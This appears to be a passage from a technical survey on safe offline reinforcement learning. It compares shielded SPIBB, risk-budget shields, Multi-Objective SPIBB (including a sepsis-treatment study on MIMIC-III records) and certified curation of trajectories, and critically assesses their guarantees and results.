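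Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable. A shield that limits the total risk has to depend on what has already happened. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy a risk budget that it carries from step to step. In the ten-stage task with a budget of 0.2, a policy that survives one hasty action has 0.111 left, because $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.111 = 0.2$. If it survives a second, it has 0.012 left and may then take another hasty action with probability at most about 12%. *RECREG* (2026) sets a separate budget for every step and proves that the policy stays safe with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if the budgets add up to at most $\epsilon$ and a safe backup policy exists.

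Enforcing a limit on total risk can restrict policies that already meet it. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) give an example in which chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability, and each state has a safe action and a fatal one. The user accepts a total risk of 0.5, so a policy may take the fatal action in one of the states but not in both. A shield has information only about the state the agent reached, not about what the policy would have done in the other. To enforce the limit, it therefore has to block the fatal action in at least one state, even for some policies that were within the limit. Heck and colleagues conclude that no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged.

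The budget method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can also use transition probabilities estimated from samples, and its guarantee then holds with high confidence. But their experiments drew 10 to 20,000 samples of every state-action pair from a simulator, coverage that logged data rarely provide. With too few samples, the uncertainty was sometimes so large that they could not build a shield.

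### Results with and without the shield

Galesloot and colleagues compared SPIBB and the variance-based method DUIPI, each with and without a shield. They ran each experiment 1,000 times, estimated the baseline from the data and set $\delta = 0.1$. They measured dataset size in trajectories, except on Wet Chicken, where they used transitions.

| Benchmark | States | Unsafe states | Accepted risk $\theta$ | SPIBB's count threshold |
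|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 50 | five traps | 0.2 | 3 |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | waterfall | 0.2 | 7 |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | holes in the ice | 0.2 | 3 |
| Pacman | about 118,000 | contact with a ghost | 0.01 | 3 |

With small datasets, the shielded methods generally did better on average, and their advantage was larger in the worst 1% of runs. On Pacman, at every dataset size, the worst 1% of runs with a shield did better than the average run without one. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well.

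Galesloot and colleagues give two reasons why the gain from shielding is largest with little data. First, estimates are least reliable then, so an unshielded method is more likely to pick a dangerous action by mistake. Second, SPIBB copies the baseline in most states when data is scarce, and the shielded baseline is safer than the original. A further reason is that the shield is given the unsafe states and the possible transitions, regardless of the dataset's size. The unshielded methods lack this information, so it probably accounts for part of the gain. A fairer comparison would also give SPIBB a simple rule against actions that can lead straight into an unsafe state.

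The statistical guarantee explains little of the Pacman result. At $\theta = 0.01$, an action that might lead directly to a ghost must be recorded roughly 80,000 times in the same state before the shield can allow it. Few of the 470,000 state-action pairs will ever have that many records, so the fallback rule probably accounts for much of the result.

The experiments use the return to measure safety. Only unsafe states have negative rewards, so a negative expected return means that a policy sometimes enters one. The shielded methods' average return stayed above zero on three benchmarks and started slightly below zero on the random environments, where many actions carry some risk of a trap. A policy with a positive return can still be unsafe. The delivery robot's fast route, for example, has a return of 3 but leads to a crash on one trip in twenty. The evidence of safety is clearer on Frozen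 Lake, where the shielded policies learned from small datasets earned just above zero by staying away from both the holes and the goal.

More data can also make the shielded baseline worse, as happened on some benchmarks. The intervals shrink while $\theta$ stays the same, so the shield allows more actions, including some that carry a real but acceptable risk. To keep the early level of caution, a user would have to lower $\theta$ as the dataset grows.

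### Requiring no loss on several rewards

A constraint on recorded harm avoids the need to label states. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the log contains several reward signals, such as profit and damage. The user chooses how much weight each signal gets in the objective, but the new policy must do at least as well as the baseline on each one. If deliveries and crashes were the two signals, the delivery robot could not switch to the fast route, because more deliveries can't make up for more crashes.

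The algorithm maximises the weighted sum of the signals within Soft-SPIBB's error budget $\epsilon$. For each signal $k$ it also requires, in every state,

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\, \big[ Q_k^{\pi_b}(s,a) - v_k^{\pi_b}(s) \big] \ge 0 ,$$

with values computed in the estimated model. The new policy must therefore be advantageous over the baseline on every signal, in the sense used for Soft-SPIBB. The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy loses at most

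$$\frac{\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

on any signal, from any state. Extra signals cost almost nothing statistically, because their number appears only inside a logarithm.

The proof applies the first Soft-SPIBB theorem to each signal, so it has the same gap that Scholl found in that theorem's use of Hoeffding's inequality. The bound is also loose. In the grid experiments $\gamma$ was 0.99, so even the smallest budget tested, 0.01, allows a loss of $V_{\max}$ on every signal.

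This guarantee is relative to the baseline, unlike the shield's. If one signal records a penalty of 1 for entering an unsafe state that ends the episode, its expected undiscounted total is the probability of entering such a state. The constraint then keeps that probability near the baseline's, even if the baseline often enters unsafe states. A shield can make such a baseline safer, but it doesn't limit the policy's total risk.

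### Grid worlds and sepsis treatment

Satija and colleagues first tested the method on 100 random 10 × 10 grids in which about 30% of the cells were pits. One signal rewarded reaching the goal quickly, and the other gave a penalty of 1 for each step in a pit. The datasets had 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 trajectories. A run counted as a failure if the new policy did worse than the baseline on either signal.

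Maximising the weighted sum alone failed often at every dataset size. Adding constraints without the error budget still failed often on small datasets because the constraint estimates were unreliable. The full method kept the average failure rate below the permitted 10%, although larger budgets led to more failures. A version of high-confidence policy improvement that tests each signal separately was also safe, but it improved the policy less when both methods used tuned settings.

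The medical test used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis from the public MIMIC-III database. Satija and colleagues grouped 48 clinical variables into 750 states and defined 25 actions, each a combination of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The first signal was 100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. The second was a penalty of 10 for every treatment that appeared fewer than ten times in that state in the training data. The table shows the estimated survival return, then the rare-treatment penalty, where lower is better. The clinicians had a survival return of 64.8 and a penalty of 13.6.

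| Weights on survival and rarity | Weighted sum only | With constraints, no error budget | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 97.7 / 27.6 | 91.6 / 15.2 | 66.1 / 13.4 |
| 1 and 1 | 87.2 / 2.4 | 86.8 / 2.5 | 86.8 / 2.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 58.3 / 0.04 | 76.1 / 0.07 | 76.1 / 0.07 |

Only the full method did at least as well as the clinicians on both signals in all three rows. The recommended treatments also differed. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressors. The policy trained only on survival recommended vasopressors in 562 of those states, including large doses in 295. The full method with equal weights recommended them in 93, including large doses in 47.

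These figures are estimates from old records, not evidence that any patient would have lived longer, and Satija and colleagues warn against using the policies in hospitals. The doctors may also have reacted to things the records omit, which can bias both the policies and the estimates. The full method's estimated survival return was 20 points lower when survival was the only goal than when rarity counted equally. This is odd because the constraints were the same, but separately tuned settings may explain it. The second signal measures unfamiliarity, so it protects against poor estimates more than against a known medical harm.

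### What the user must know, and pairs with no records

| | Shielded SPIBB | Multi-objective SPIBB |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Labels for unsafe and target states | A recorded cost for every kind of harm |
| Environment | Which transitions are possible | Nothing beyond the data |
| Baseline | Estimated from the data in the experiments | Assumed known |
| Pair with no records | Allowed only if every possible next state is safe enough, apart from the fallback | Keeps the baseline's probability |

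For a state-action pair with no records, the shield's intervals run from almost 0 to 1, so the worst case moves nearly all the probability to the most dangerous next state. If the pair still passes, SPIBB copies the shielded baseline's probability for it. This can introduce an action that nobody has tried. Suppose there are four actions, and an estimated baseline takes the first half the time and never takes the second. If the shield blocks only the first and splits its probability equally among the other three, the second gets about 17%.

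The multi-objective method can't do this, because its error function is infinite at a count of zero. It can also miss harms that don't appear in the data. If an action causes a disaster 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 records of the action contain no disaster. The estimated cost is then zero, and the policy can use the action more often, within the error budget. The shield would still account for the disaster if the user listed that transition as possible.

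### Certifying the training data

People can sometimes judge whether a whole episode went badly even when they can't label states or specify a cost for each step. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses such judgments to select trajectories and then trains a policy to imitate them. A neural network first learns from comparisons of short clips which states look safer, and it scores each trajectory by the average over its states. A random sample of 200 trajectories, each labelled as within or over a cost budget, then determines the lowest score a trajectory may have and still be selected.

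The procedure starts with the top 15% of trajectories and tests whether more than a quarter of them could be unsafe. About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall in this group, and at a failure probability of 0.1 the group passes if at most four of those 30 are unsafe. The procedure then tries larger groups until one fails. If the first group fails, the procedure returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

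The probability of certifying a selection that is more than a quarter unsafe is at most 0.1. As with high-confidence policy improvement, this bound doesn't limit the share of issued certificates that are wrong. On one robot task, fewer than 1% of label samples led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong.

The guarantee covers the training data but does not extend to the trained policy. On 15 simulated robot tasks, the procedure issued certificates on four, while the trained policies stayed within the cost budget on 12. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even imitating only safe trajectories gave an average cost of 37 on that task. The labels and comparisons came from the simulators' cost functions, so the procedure has not been tested with human judgments.

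Haroon and Fleming had to run the policies to bound the policies' own risk. Pooling all 15 tasks, they put the probability that an episode exceeds its budget at 22%, compared with 63% for policies that imitate the whole dataset. A policy can therefore meet a budget on average and still exceed it in many episodes.
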